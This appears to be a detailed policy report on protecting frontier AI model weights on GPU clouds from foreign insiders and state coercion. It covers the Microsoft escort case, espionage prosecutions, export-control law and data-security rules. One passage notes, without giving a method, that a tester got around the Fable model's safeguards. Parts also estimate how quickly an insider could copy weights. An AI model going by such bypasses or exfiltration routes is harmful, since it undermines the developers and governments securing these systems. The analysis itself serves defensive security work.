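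A careful official could have asked who the "non-screened personnel" were. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said nobody had asked the vendor the perfect question, "with every conceivable prohibited condition spelled out." When ProPublica first asked about the program, a spokesperson for the department's IT agency contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who had heard of it.

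Outside assessors didn't fill the gap. The government relies on private firms to check cloud companies' security plans, and the cloud companies choose and pay those firms. Microsoft said it had demonstrated escorting to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos rejected a former Microsoft employee's accusation that its approval was for sale.

The Pentagon didn't learn for years which countries the engineers worked in, even though it had far more leverage over Microsoft than an AI startup has over its GPU provider. A provider can describe its approval process accurately without disclosing where the people who go through it are located.

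### The Pentagon's response

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department clouds on July 18, 2025, three days after ProPublica first reported the practice. The department ordered a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programs the same day, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*. Microsoft had also used engineers in China on clouds for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested that it would stop doing so.

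ProPublica reported that in late August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal "letter of concern" to Microsoft, a new outside audit of the escort program, and an investigation of the China-based engineers. Investigators were to find out, among other things, whether the engineers had put anything in the code.

In September the department issued new rules that, according to ProPublica, allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its clouds. An escort must be technically qualified in the system involved. Providers must keep detailed logs that identify the escort, the foreign engineer and the engineer's country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

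The department therefore kept the practice of escorting and tried to fix it. In July, Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access its systems. A month later, his office said that using them for infrastructure support might be an acceptable risk, depending on the country, if they had "view-only" access. That would make model weights much safer, because nobody can copy 2 terabytes by watching a shared screen, although an observer could still learn a lot about how to break in.

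Congress made the ban law in December 2025 through the annual defense policy act. ProPublica reports that it applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and covers both direct and indirect access. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) lists the ban as section 1692 and says it applies even when an American supervises the work, which rules out escorting for those countries. The department must also review its existing cloud contracts for violations.

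Accounts of the law differ on whether it bans people by location or by citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain countries, and ProPublica likewise refers to anyone "based in" them. GovWin IQ, writing before the president signed the act, describes a ban on citizens of those countries. The first reading would bar an American living in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen living in Seattle, and the second would do the reverse. A provider should follow the statute's wording, since relying on a summary could lead it to remove the wrong people.

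Stefanik's earlier *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) went further and proposed excluding everyone who was not a citizen of the United States or an allied country. It also covered people who only receive technical details such as network architecture, security controls or access logs. This definition of access is sensible because such details help an attacker even if the person who learns them never touches the system.

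None of this protects an ordinary AI developer. Section 1692 applies to the Pentagon's own cloud systems. Section 1513 of the same act, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, directs the department to write security requirements for contractors that develop, store or host AI systems for it, and expressly includes model weights. The strictest requirements are to resemble those for national security systems. But a GPU cloud with no Pentagon contract would not be covered, so a commercial developer has to get similar promises through its own contract.

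Nobody has publicly linked an escorted engineer to a theft or breach, and the official report on China's 2023 theft of US government emails from Microsoft's cloud did not mention escorts. In July 2026, the Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything, and it has published no result from the audit. Congress was due to receive a briefing by June 2026 and annual briefings after that. Silence about a counterintelligence investigation is weak evidence either way, and investigators might also mistake a flaw planted deliberately in 2018 for an ordinary bug. The case does establish that a large, heavily supervised cloud company gave people in a hostile state's jurisdiction a way to run commands on sensitive machines for years, with inadequate checks.

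### Two prosecuted cases

In two cases, insiders at American technology companies stole data to benefit foreign states, but neither case involved taking a customer's model from a cloud.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in California, joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers. From 2022 he copied more than two thousand pages of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the systems that coordinate them. He pasted the material into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he secretly took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage,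 each with a maximum sentence of 15 years, and seven counts of trade-secret theft.

To prove the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that the government had recruited him. He was more like an ambitious founder hoping for state support than a trained spy. The documents he took were also thousands of times smaller than a frontier model's weights and much easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

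The second case, at Twitter, involved a job much like those at a GPU cloud. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was a site reliability engineer in San Francisco who helped keep the service running. Prosecutors say that in 2015, on behalf of Saudi officials, he looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts, including accounts of dissidents. His access let him read that data even though his job gave him no reason to. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after managers confronted him and has never stood trial.

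His colleague Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who managed media partnerships, accepted a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court later agreed to decide where prosecutors could try one of the charges.

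All three men worked in California. A provider that moved every privileged job to the United States would have stopped none of them.

### Pressure through family, property and travel

Location still matters for coercion, because a government can summon an engineer who lives in its territory, hold them overnight and take their laptop. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to "meaningfully resist" a direct request from the security forces. He also said that officials could more quietly ask people already in the jobs what they know.

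An engineer who has moved abroad is much harder to reach, but the home government may still have some leverage:

- It can threaten or question parents, siblings or a former spouse who stayed behind.
- It can freeze an apartment, a bank account or an inheritance.
- It can wait until the engineer comes home for a wedding or a funeral.

An engineer who visits their home country for two weeks a year is as exposed to its government's pressure during that time as a resident. A foreign passport may not protect them. In July 2025, China prevented a Wells Fargo banker from leaving the country, although she was an American citizen who lived in the United States. The Chinese government said she was involved in a criminal case, and there is no public evidence that it wanted access to the bank's systems. But it could use the same power to pressure an engineer whose login gives access to a customer's model.

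Residence is therefore a better guide than citizenship to what a state can force someone to do. A Russian citizen who has lived in Amsterdam for ten years, has no close relatives in Russia and never goes back is probably harder for Moscow to coerce than a Dutch citizen who works remotely from St. Petersburg. Citizenship still has legal consequences. US export law may treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, and some states claim duties from their citizens wherever they live. But a government needs something within its reach to enforce such a claim, such as the person or a close relative.

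A provider can manage the risk from an engineer's travel more easily than the risk from threats to their relatives. It can suspend the engineer's access during a trip to a listed country, lend them an empty laptop and restore access after a conversation on their return. But it can't protect relatives in another country, and an engineer who expects to lose their job after reporting a threat will probably hide it. A provider has a better chance of hearing about a threat in time if it promises engineers who report one paid leave from privileged work, with no penalty.

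### Screening by origin

Many engineers object that looking for foreign ties amounts to suspecting people because of where they were born. Erickson told ProPublica that he had no reason to suspect someone more "just based on their country of origin." US law generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, or by citizenship against permanent residents and refugees, with exceptions such as government contracts that require citizens.

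The China Initiative gives the objection more weight. The US Justice Department launched this campaign against Chinese economic espionage in 2018, and it led to charges against academics of Chinese descent. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. The department ended the program in February 2022, after critics said it treated scientists as suspects because of their ancestry.

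Screening by origin also misses some people who secretly work for foreign states. Abouammo was an American citizen, as were Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, the American intelligence officials who spied for Cuba and Russia. If a state knows that a company distrusts one group, it can recruit from another. A ban on foreign citizens would have kept out Ding and Alzabarah, but also many colleagues who did nothing wrong and whose skills the company needed. Screening might even help a recruiter, who could offer sympathy to an engineer passed over for promotion because of their birthplace.

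A rule about location avoids most of this. "Nobody may use privileged access from Russia" applies equally to Russian, American and Dutch engineers, and it addresses a state's actual power over them. It still falls harder on people with family there, who must give up either access or visits. A provider could ask the few people with the deepest access the same questions about relatives, debts and outside jobs, whatever their nationality. RAND's highest security level would call for much deeper vetting.

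An honest engineer in Beijing has no safe way to refuse the police. Erickson was right about origin, but his separate claim that employees based in other countries posed no extra threat is therefore much harder to defend.

### How much the usual safeguards help

Serious cloud providers already limit their own staff, and four of the usual measures deserve a closer look.

With time-limited access, an engineer has no permanent login and requests a temporary one when something breaks, which might expire after an hour. This greatly reduces the number of people who can read a machine at any moment and makes a stolen password much less useful. But an hour at 10 gigabits per second is enough to copy the example model twice. If the provider also capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, an engineer could copy only 45 gigabytes in that hour, about 2% of the weights. Such a cap is often practical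 because customers exchange little data with a model that answers in text. Planned transfers of checkpoints would need a separate, approved route, and the provider would also need to monitor the network engineers who could lift the cap.

Approval by two people works only if the second person can understand the request and is free to refuse it. The digital escorts could not understand the requests they supervised, and a colleague in the same office, under the same manager and government, may not be free to refuse. The approver should therefore be an engineer who knows the system and lives in a different country from the requester. Even then, this approval does not protect against a lawful order to the company, because its managers can tell both people to comply.

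Recording engineers' sessions is cheap and gives investigators the records they need after a theft, although it can't recover stolen weights. The recordings must include the contents of any script an engineer runs, not just its name, and engineers must not be able to edit them. Recordings deter theft less when the police can't reach the thief. An engineer in Dublin who knows about the recording risks prison, but one who lives in the state that ordered the theft risks very little. Alzabarah avoided arrest by flying to Saudi Arabia.

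With regional support teams, only people in the same country or region as the machines can log in to them. This is the most direct way to reduce the number of governments involved, and large companies have shown that it is feasible. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026 and says that only EU residents operate it. A GPU cloud with a few hundred engineers would find this harder, because it needs staff on duty overnight in each region, and the one person who understands a failing storage system may live on another continent. When an outage costs the customer thousands of dollars an hour, the local team will be tempted to share a screen with that person and paste in whatever they suggest, which amounts to digital escorting by staff without security clearances.

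Regional teams also do almost nothing to reduce the risk of malicious code changes, because the provider usually writes its software once and installs it everywhere. To guard against such changes, the provider should have a qualified reviewer in another country approve every change to the control plane and firmware, and should install each change on a few of its own machines before any customer's. Customers with valuable model weights could ask for a delay of several days before routine updates, although urgent security fixes can't wait that long.

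A provider can often avoid giving anyone access to a customer's data. When a GPU fails, software can move the customer's job to a spare server and wipe the broken one before a technician logs in. This requires spare machines and won't fix every fault, especially in shared storage, but it avoids many cases where a support engineer would see the data.

Some clouds also let the customer approve each request for access to its data. This is stronger than approval by a second employee, because someone outside the company can refuse, and a provider complying with a secret order would have to bypass the step. But the provider's software enforces the approval step, so the customer still has to trust the people who write the control plane.

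## Is giving a foreign national access to model weights an export?

Giving a foreign national access to model weights can be an export. US export law treats showing certain technology to a foreign national in California much like shipping it to that person's home country. It is harder to tell which models this applies to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, which the Trump administration runs under an unpublished framework. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

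A GPU cloud with foreign engineers or data centers therefore has to work from the published regulations and the government's treatment of the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026.

### Exports, reexports and releases

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, administers them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the main terms:

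- An export is sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including over a network.
- A reexport is sending an item that is subject to the regulations from one foreign country to another.
- A release happens when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing.
- A deemed export is a release to a foreigner inside the United States. The same release in another country, for example to an Indian engineer in Finland, is a deemed reexport.

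An export doesn't always need a license. The exporter needs one if BIS has put the item on its control list with a restriction for the destination country, or if the recipient, the use or the destination itself is restricted. Most other items can go to most countries without a license.

Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, so the answer depends on which of these weights are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer could argue that weights resemble object code, since they are numbers that only a machine can use. If a court agreed, giving weights to a foreign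 employee in California would not be a deemed export, although sending them to Finland would still be an export.

BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. A repair engineer who could open a checkpoint file but never does has therefore not received the weights, though the provider would need good logs to show this.

The regulations also cover passwords and keys. Anyone who hands one over knowing it will lead to an unauthorized release needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself. An engineer who uses a login to take controlled technology also breaks the rule, even if nobody else sees it.

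### Which nationality counts

US citizens and permanent residents (green-card holders) are outside the deemed-export rule, whatever other passports they hold. For everyone else, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that nationality normally depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer born in Iran who later becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, while a Canadian who later becomes a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. A temporary work permit does not change a person's nationality under the rule.

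The test ignores relatives and other sources of pressure, so a green-card holder with parents in Moscow is outside the rule entirely.

The rules for staff outside the United States come closer to measuring exposure. A foreign company that may lawfully hold a technology can share it with regular employees who are nationals of certain close US partner countries, if the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States. For employees of other nationalities, one option is to screen for "substantive contacts" with countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China and Russia. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, a home there, a salary from there or continuing contact with their nationals. An engineer who phones a brother in St. Petersburg every week could count as having such contacts, and the company would then have to presume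 a risk of diversion.

### The January 2025 control on closed weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and added closed model weights to the control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, required a license to export these weights to any country.

The entry covers the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting both pre-training and later training, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a trillion parameters would then reach the threshold after

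10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 17 trillion.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes several exemptions from the control. Open weights are exempt. So is a closed model built on an open one, unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever is higher. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model is also exempt.

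That last exemption raises the threshold as open models improve. It is awkward to apply because a developer has to estimate how much computation it would take to match someone else's benchmark scores.

The rule covered deemed exports, but with a large exception. According to the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, the license requirement does not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in certain favored countries. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists these as the United States and 18 partners, including Finland and the Netherlands. A Chinese citizen with a regular job at an American AI laboratory or at a Dutch-owned cloud in Missouri would therefore need no license to read the weights. A foreign engineer at Core42's site in Minneapolis would need one, because Core42's parent company is in Abu Dhabi.

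Contractors can count as regular employees only if they work for the company full-time, exclusively, long-term and under its direction. An outside firm that answers support tickets for ten clouds would not qualify.

The main exemption for actual exports is a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which lets companies from the favored countries receive controlled weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* also requires the building where they store the weights to meet three of the security guidelines that BIS wrote for approved data centers. Israel isn't on the favored list, but Nebius's engineers there could still use the exception because their parent company is Dutch.

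Weights above the threshold are subject to US rules even if a foreign company trains them in a foreign data center, as long as that data center runs on controlled American-designed chips. Sending the weights to another country or passing them to a new user in the same country would then require a license.

### What governs weights now

The control on closed weights is still law, but the government does not enforce it. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Many people, including Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review's essayist, took this as a repeal.

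The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) shows that they were mistaken. GAO, which works for Congress, asked Commerce about the announcement. The department replied that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress before applying it. The provisions on model weights were still in the Code in August 2026.

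A provider that ignores the weights control today is unlikely to face a penalty. But a later administration could resume enforcement without writing a new rule, so a company signing a five-year contract would be wise to record which foreign staff and sites hold its weights.

With that control set aside, the ordinary parts of the EAR still apply to weights that count as technology. These rules require a license for embargoed countries, for many blacklisted companies and for some military uses. Publicly released weights are mostly outside the regulations.

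The government can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing anything first. The administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August 2026 and kept the text secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A cloud provider therefore cannot check whether the framework restricts where developers host their models or who may maintain the machines.

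### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most capable models. A tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use the models for hacking. Anthropic replied publicly that the flaw was minor and that other available models could do the same things.

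Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a license to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

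Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

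BIS often uses "is informed" letters. They usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering all foreign nationals was unprecedented. It was also the first use of the emerging-technology power, an export-control expert told Reuters, whose report Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

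#### Was the letter lawful?

Critics objected most to the idea that using a model over the internet is an export. A user who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting millions of the model's answers and training another model on them. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because a skilled person can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

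Rozenshtein raises a separate theory that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking the whole model.

Four House members, two from each party, also objected to the procedure, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute prescribes for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

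Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out, according to The Next Web (2026). A week later, the government withdrew the controls that the company was challenging.

#### Foreign staff and foreign hosting

The letter applied to Anthropic's own employees if they were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. This was legally its strongest part, because an employee who opens the weights receives the technology itself, so the dispute over remote access doesn't arise. But Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

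The phrase "any destination worldwide" also covered foreign hosting. Anthropic would have needed a license to copy the weights to a data center in Finland, even if it had rented the machines from an American company.

On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Foreign engineers at a company that merely hosted the model would have been exempt only if their employer was on the list. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

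The government withdrew all the controls, including those on deemed exports, on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had made several security commitments in return and that Fable was back online worldwide on July 1.

The precedent matters more for GPU clouds than the 18 days of restrictions. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure could trigger license requirements, whether they work inside or outside the United States. On a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with the models' hacking abilities. The firm suggests BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so companies would know in advance whether a model was covered. BIS has a holding category for this purpose, where entries normally expire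 after a year unless the agency moves them to a permanent category.

### The exclusion for encrypted data

BIS doesn't treat sending, taking or storing technology as an export if it meets four conditions:

- The technology is unclassified.
- It is encrypted end to end. This means that it stays unreadable between the sender's security boundary and the recipient's, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
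- The encryption complies with the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is equally effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in a D:5 country.

The sender and recipient can be the same person, so a developer may store an encrypted backup abroad for its own use. Someone who can copy the file but can't decrypt it has not received the technology.

Encrypted data does not qualify for the exclusion if the cloud provider holds the keys, because a third party then has the means to decrypt it. Many storage services encrypt files by default with provider-managed keys, so a developer has to choose a different setting or encrypt the files before uploading them.

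Weights in use on a GPU are less likely to qualify for the exclusion, because they are normally unencrypted and the exclusion covers sending, taking and storing data but not computing on it. Once a server in Finland decrypts the weights, a readable copy exists in Finland.

A developer could argue that the rented server lies within its own security boundary, so the weights stayed encrypted from one boundary to the other. The argument is weak on an ordinary cloud, where the provider's administrators may be able to read the server's memory or take the keys from it. Confidential computing would strengthen the argument by keeping those administrators out. Even then, the regulation does not address data that a processor is using, and a cautious developer would treat decryption abroad as an export.

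### Finland, Amsterdam and Shanghai

Suppose that an American developer has a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold and rents machines from a Dutch-owned GPU cloud.

**Encrypted weights in Finland.** The developer encrypts a checkpoint to the required standard, stores it in Finland and keeps the keys in the United States. The developer doesn't need a license, because the regulations don't count this as an export. It probably wouldn't have needed one during the June restrictions either, since the letter controlled exports.

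If the developer later decrypts the checkpoint on GPUs in Finland to run the model, it should assume it has exported the weights to Finland. Under the 2025 control as written, it would need a license or the AIA exception, which would be available if the building met the security guidelines. In practice, it needs no license today because BIS does not enforce the control and Finland is a close partner.

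If a Russian citizen who flies to Missouri to repair a cluster has permanent residence in the Netherlands, and obtained it after his Russian citizenship, export law treats him as Dutch. Replacing a failed GPU reveals no weights, so it is not a release. If he has to open the weights, that is a deemed export to the Netherlands, but it currently needs no license. Even under the 2025 control, he would be exempt as a regular employee of a Dutch company.

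If he has only a temporary Dutch permit, he counts as Russian. The 2025 control's exemption for regular employees would still cover him, but the provider should also check the separate export rules on Russia before giving him access. If he does the repair remotely from Amsterdam and the weights appear on his screen or reach his laptop, that is an ordinary export to the Netherlands.

**An engineer in China** works for the same Dutch company and logs in to the Missouri cluster from Shanghai. If she opens or copies the weights, the data leave the United States, so this is an actual export to China rather than a deemed export. Her citizenship hardly matters, because a Dutch engineer in Shanghai would also be receiving the weights in China.

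Under the 2025 control, this access would need a license. The exemption for regular employees covers only deemed exports and reexports, and the AIA exception excludes recipients in D:5 countries. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the company receiving the weights were headquartered outside the favored countries, as a Chinese support contractor would be.

The foreign national generally needs no export license today because the 2025 control is not being enforced, but she would need one if, for example, the provider knew that the weights were going to Chinese military intelligence. Other US rules may still forbid the access, including the data-security rules on "covered persons", which are people and companies linked to a country of concern. Sending her only an encrypted copy wouldn't help, because saving it on a laptop in Shanghai would break the fourth condition of the encryption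 exclusion.

| Situation | 2025 control as written | Current practice | Under a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted in Finland, developer keeps the keys | No license | No license | Probably no license |
| Decrypted on GPUs in Finland | License or AIA exception | No license | License |
| Russian citizen with Dutch permanent residence reads weights in Missouri | No license if he is a regular employee | No license | License |
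| Engineer in Shanghai reads weights remotely | License | Usually no license | License |

Current export law therefore does little to keep a developer's weights from foreign engineers. It might allow a technician in Shanghai to read an unreleased model one month and prohibit a Dutch colleague from doing so the next. A license requirement also mainly restricts companies that intend to comply. An engineer who plans to copy the weights for a foreign state won't apply for a license, although prosecutors could charge the engineer with an export violation as well as theft.

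### Foreign customers who rent American chips

The Remote Access Security Act deals mainly with foreigners who are customers rather than engineers. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a Missouri data center without any chip leaving the country. BIS has long held that this remote use is generally not an export, although selling the same chips to China requires a license.

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed it in January 2026. It was still pending in Congress on June 30, according to Mayer Brown, so BIS did not yet have that power.

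The diffusion rule was meant to cover some of these customers indirectly. To receive advanced chips under the AIA exception, a company had to promise that it would not rent them out to train controlled models for customers from outside the favored countries without BIS's permission. Commerce stopped enforcing that condition along with the rest of the rule.

If a model counts as an item subject to the EAR, the bill's power over remote access would also give BIS a much firmer basis for an order like the one to Anthropic. Mayer Brown reads the bill's existence as a sign that BIS lacks authority over remote access today. The bill would not change the rule for a cloud provider's own engineers, because an engineer who copies weights receives the technology itself.

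## Which providers do data-security and supply-chain rules shut out?

Besides export law, which controls what a developer may share with foreigners, two sets of US rules control which foreign-linked suppliers, employees and investors an American business may deal with. The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts deals that could expose large amounts of Americans' personal data to six countries. The Commerce Department can ban technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Based on public information, neither set of rules keeps Nebius out of the American market, and the Data Security Program barely protects model weights.

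### Covered persons

The Data Security Program took effect in April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes its restrictions as "effectively export controls" on personal data. The program restricts access to such data by the governments and companies of countries of concern, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. China includes Hong Kong and Macau. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still listed all six countries in July 2026.

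The restrictions also apply to covered persons. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, has the full definition. A foreign company or individual is automatically a covered person in any of these cases:

- The company is organized under the law of a country of concern or has its main place of business there.
- Countries of concern or covered persons own 50% or more of the company, directly or through other companies.
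- The individual lives mainly in a country of concern.
- The individual works for such a government or for a covered company.

US citizens, US permanent residents, people physically in the United States and companies organized solely under US law don't count as foreign. So neither a Chinese citizen working in Seattle nor an American citizen living in Shanghai is a covered person, although the Chinese police could pressure the American far more easily.

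Indirect ownership can count for more than its economic value. In one of the regulation's examples, a resident of China owns half of company A. Company A wholly owns B and C, which own 20% and 30% of company D. The Chinese resident's economic share of D is only

50% × (20% + 30%) = 25%,

but D is still a covered person, because A is one and indirectly owns half of D.

The Attorney General can also designate anyone, including an American company, as a covered person. One ground is that a country of concern owns or controls the company, once did, or is likely to. This is the only part of the definition that expressly covers past ownership.

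### The data that trigger the program

The program covers six kinds of personal data about Americans once the amount passes a threshold within 12 months.

| Data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people |
| Similar large-scale data on proteins, RNA or gene regulation | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
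| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | More than 100,000 people |

The first two rows belong to one legal category. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. There is no minimum for government-related data, which includes location data from certain sensitive government sites and personal data that a seller markets as belonging to federal employees. The program still covers data that has been encrypted or anonymized.

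### Prohibited and restricted deals

An American business may not sell or license bulk personal data to a covered person. It also may not give a covered person access to bulk genomic or related data under any kind of contract.

Most other deals that would give a covered person access to bulk data are restricted, which means they are lawful only with specified security measures. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the final rule, describes three types:

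- **Vendor agreements** are contracts for goods or services, and the definition mentions cloud computing by name.
- **Employment agreements** include board appointments. A director who lives in a country of concern could order staff to provide data, even if the director's normal duties don't require any.
- **Investment agreements** give someone a stake in a US company or US real estate. In one example, a private equity fund in a country of concern buys a majority of an American data center that will hold health records.

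Small passive investments are exempt. For instance, a covered person can buy listed shares if the holding stays below 10% and comes with no board seat or other say in management.

The rule defines access as the ability to read, copy or decrypt data, whether or not anyone does so. Security measures don't affect whether a deal counts as involving access. Using encryption to keep out its Chinese engineers therefore doesn't take a provider's contract outside the program, but it can help make the restricted contract lawful.

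The required measures come from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which published them in January 2025. The American business must secure the systems that hold the data:

- keep an inventory of equipment and a map of the network, and make a named person responsible for security;
- fix vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, approve new hardware and software before installing it, and prepare for incidents;
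- require multifactor authentication, remove old logins promptly and keep access records;
- assess the risk that a covered person could reach the data, and repeat the assessment every year.

It must also keep covered persons from seeing the data in usable form, through some combination of these methods:

- collecting less data, or masking what it collects;
- encrypting the data and keeping the keys away from covered persons and countries of concern;
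- using privacy-enhancing techniques that allow computation without revealing the underlying records;
- denying covered persons permission to open the data.

The business can't substitute other controls it considers equally good. Since October 2025 it has also had to check its data flows and vendors, and to commission audits.

These measures would greatly improve the security of model weights if a developer applied them to weights. But the program doesn't require that.

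### Are model weights covered?

The Data Security Program doesn't normally cover model weights. Its definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, expressly including trade secrets. A developer could therefore store an unreleased model with a Chinese-owned provider without triggering the program, although export law might still apply.

The main exception is a model that has memorized personal records. In the final rule's example, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk personal data, including health records, some of which the chatbot can reproduce. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The Department of Justice treats this as a prohibited sale of data if the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that users could extract the records. The example covers only access to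 a chatbot, but the same reasoning should apply to handing over the weights, because anyone who has them can query the model without limits.

Training data are more likely to bring a cloud contract under the program. Most text from the open web is exempt because it is widely available to the public. But a developer that fine-tunes a model on 20,000 American patients' private records would exceed the program's threshold for health data, and renting machines from a covered provider for that work would be a restricted transaction.

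Records of a model's use can also bring a hosting contract under the program. Names linked only to email addresses don't count as covered identifiers, but adding IP addresses makes them count. If a hosted chatbot keeps such records on more than 100,000 Americans, and a covered provider can access them, the hosting contract is restricted. Moving the user records to another provider would take the contract outside the program, even if the weights stayed where they were.

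### Commerce's power over suppliers

Commerce's supply-chain power is better suited to protecting model weights because it doesn't depend on personal data. It comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, and the regulations now in Part 791 of Title 15. Commerce can prohibit a deal involving information or communications technology, or attach conditions to it, if two things are true:

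- Someone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over designed, developed, made or supplied the technology or service.
- The deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk to US national security or to Americans' safety.

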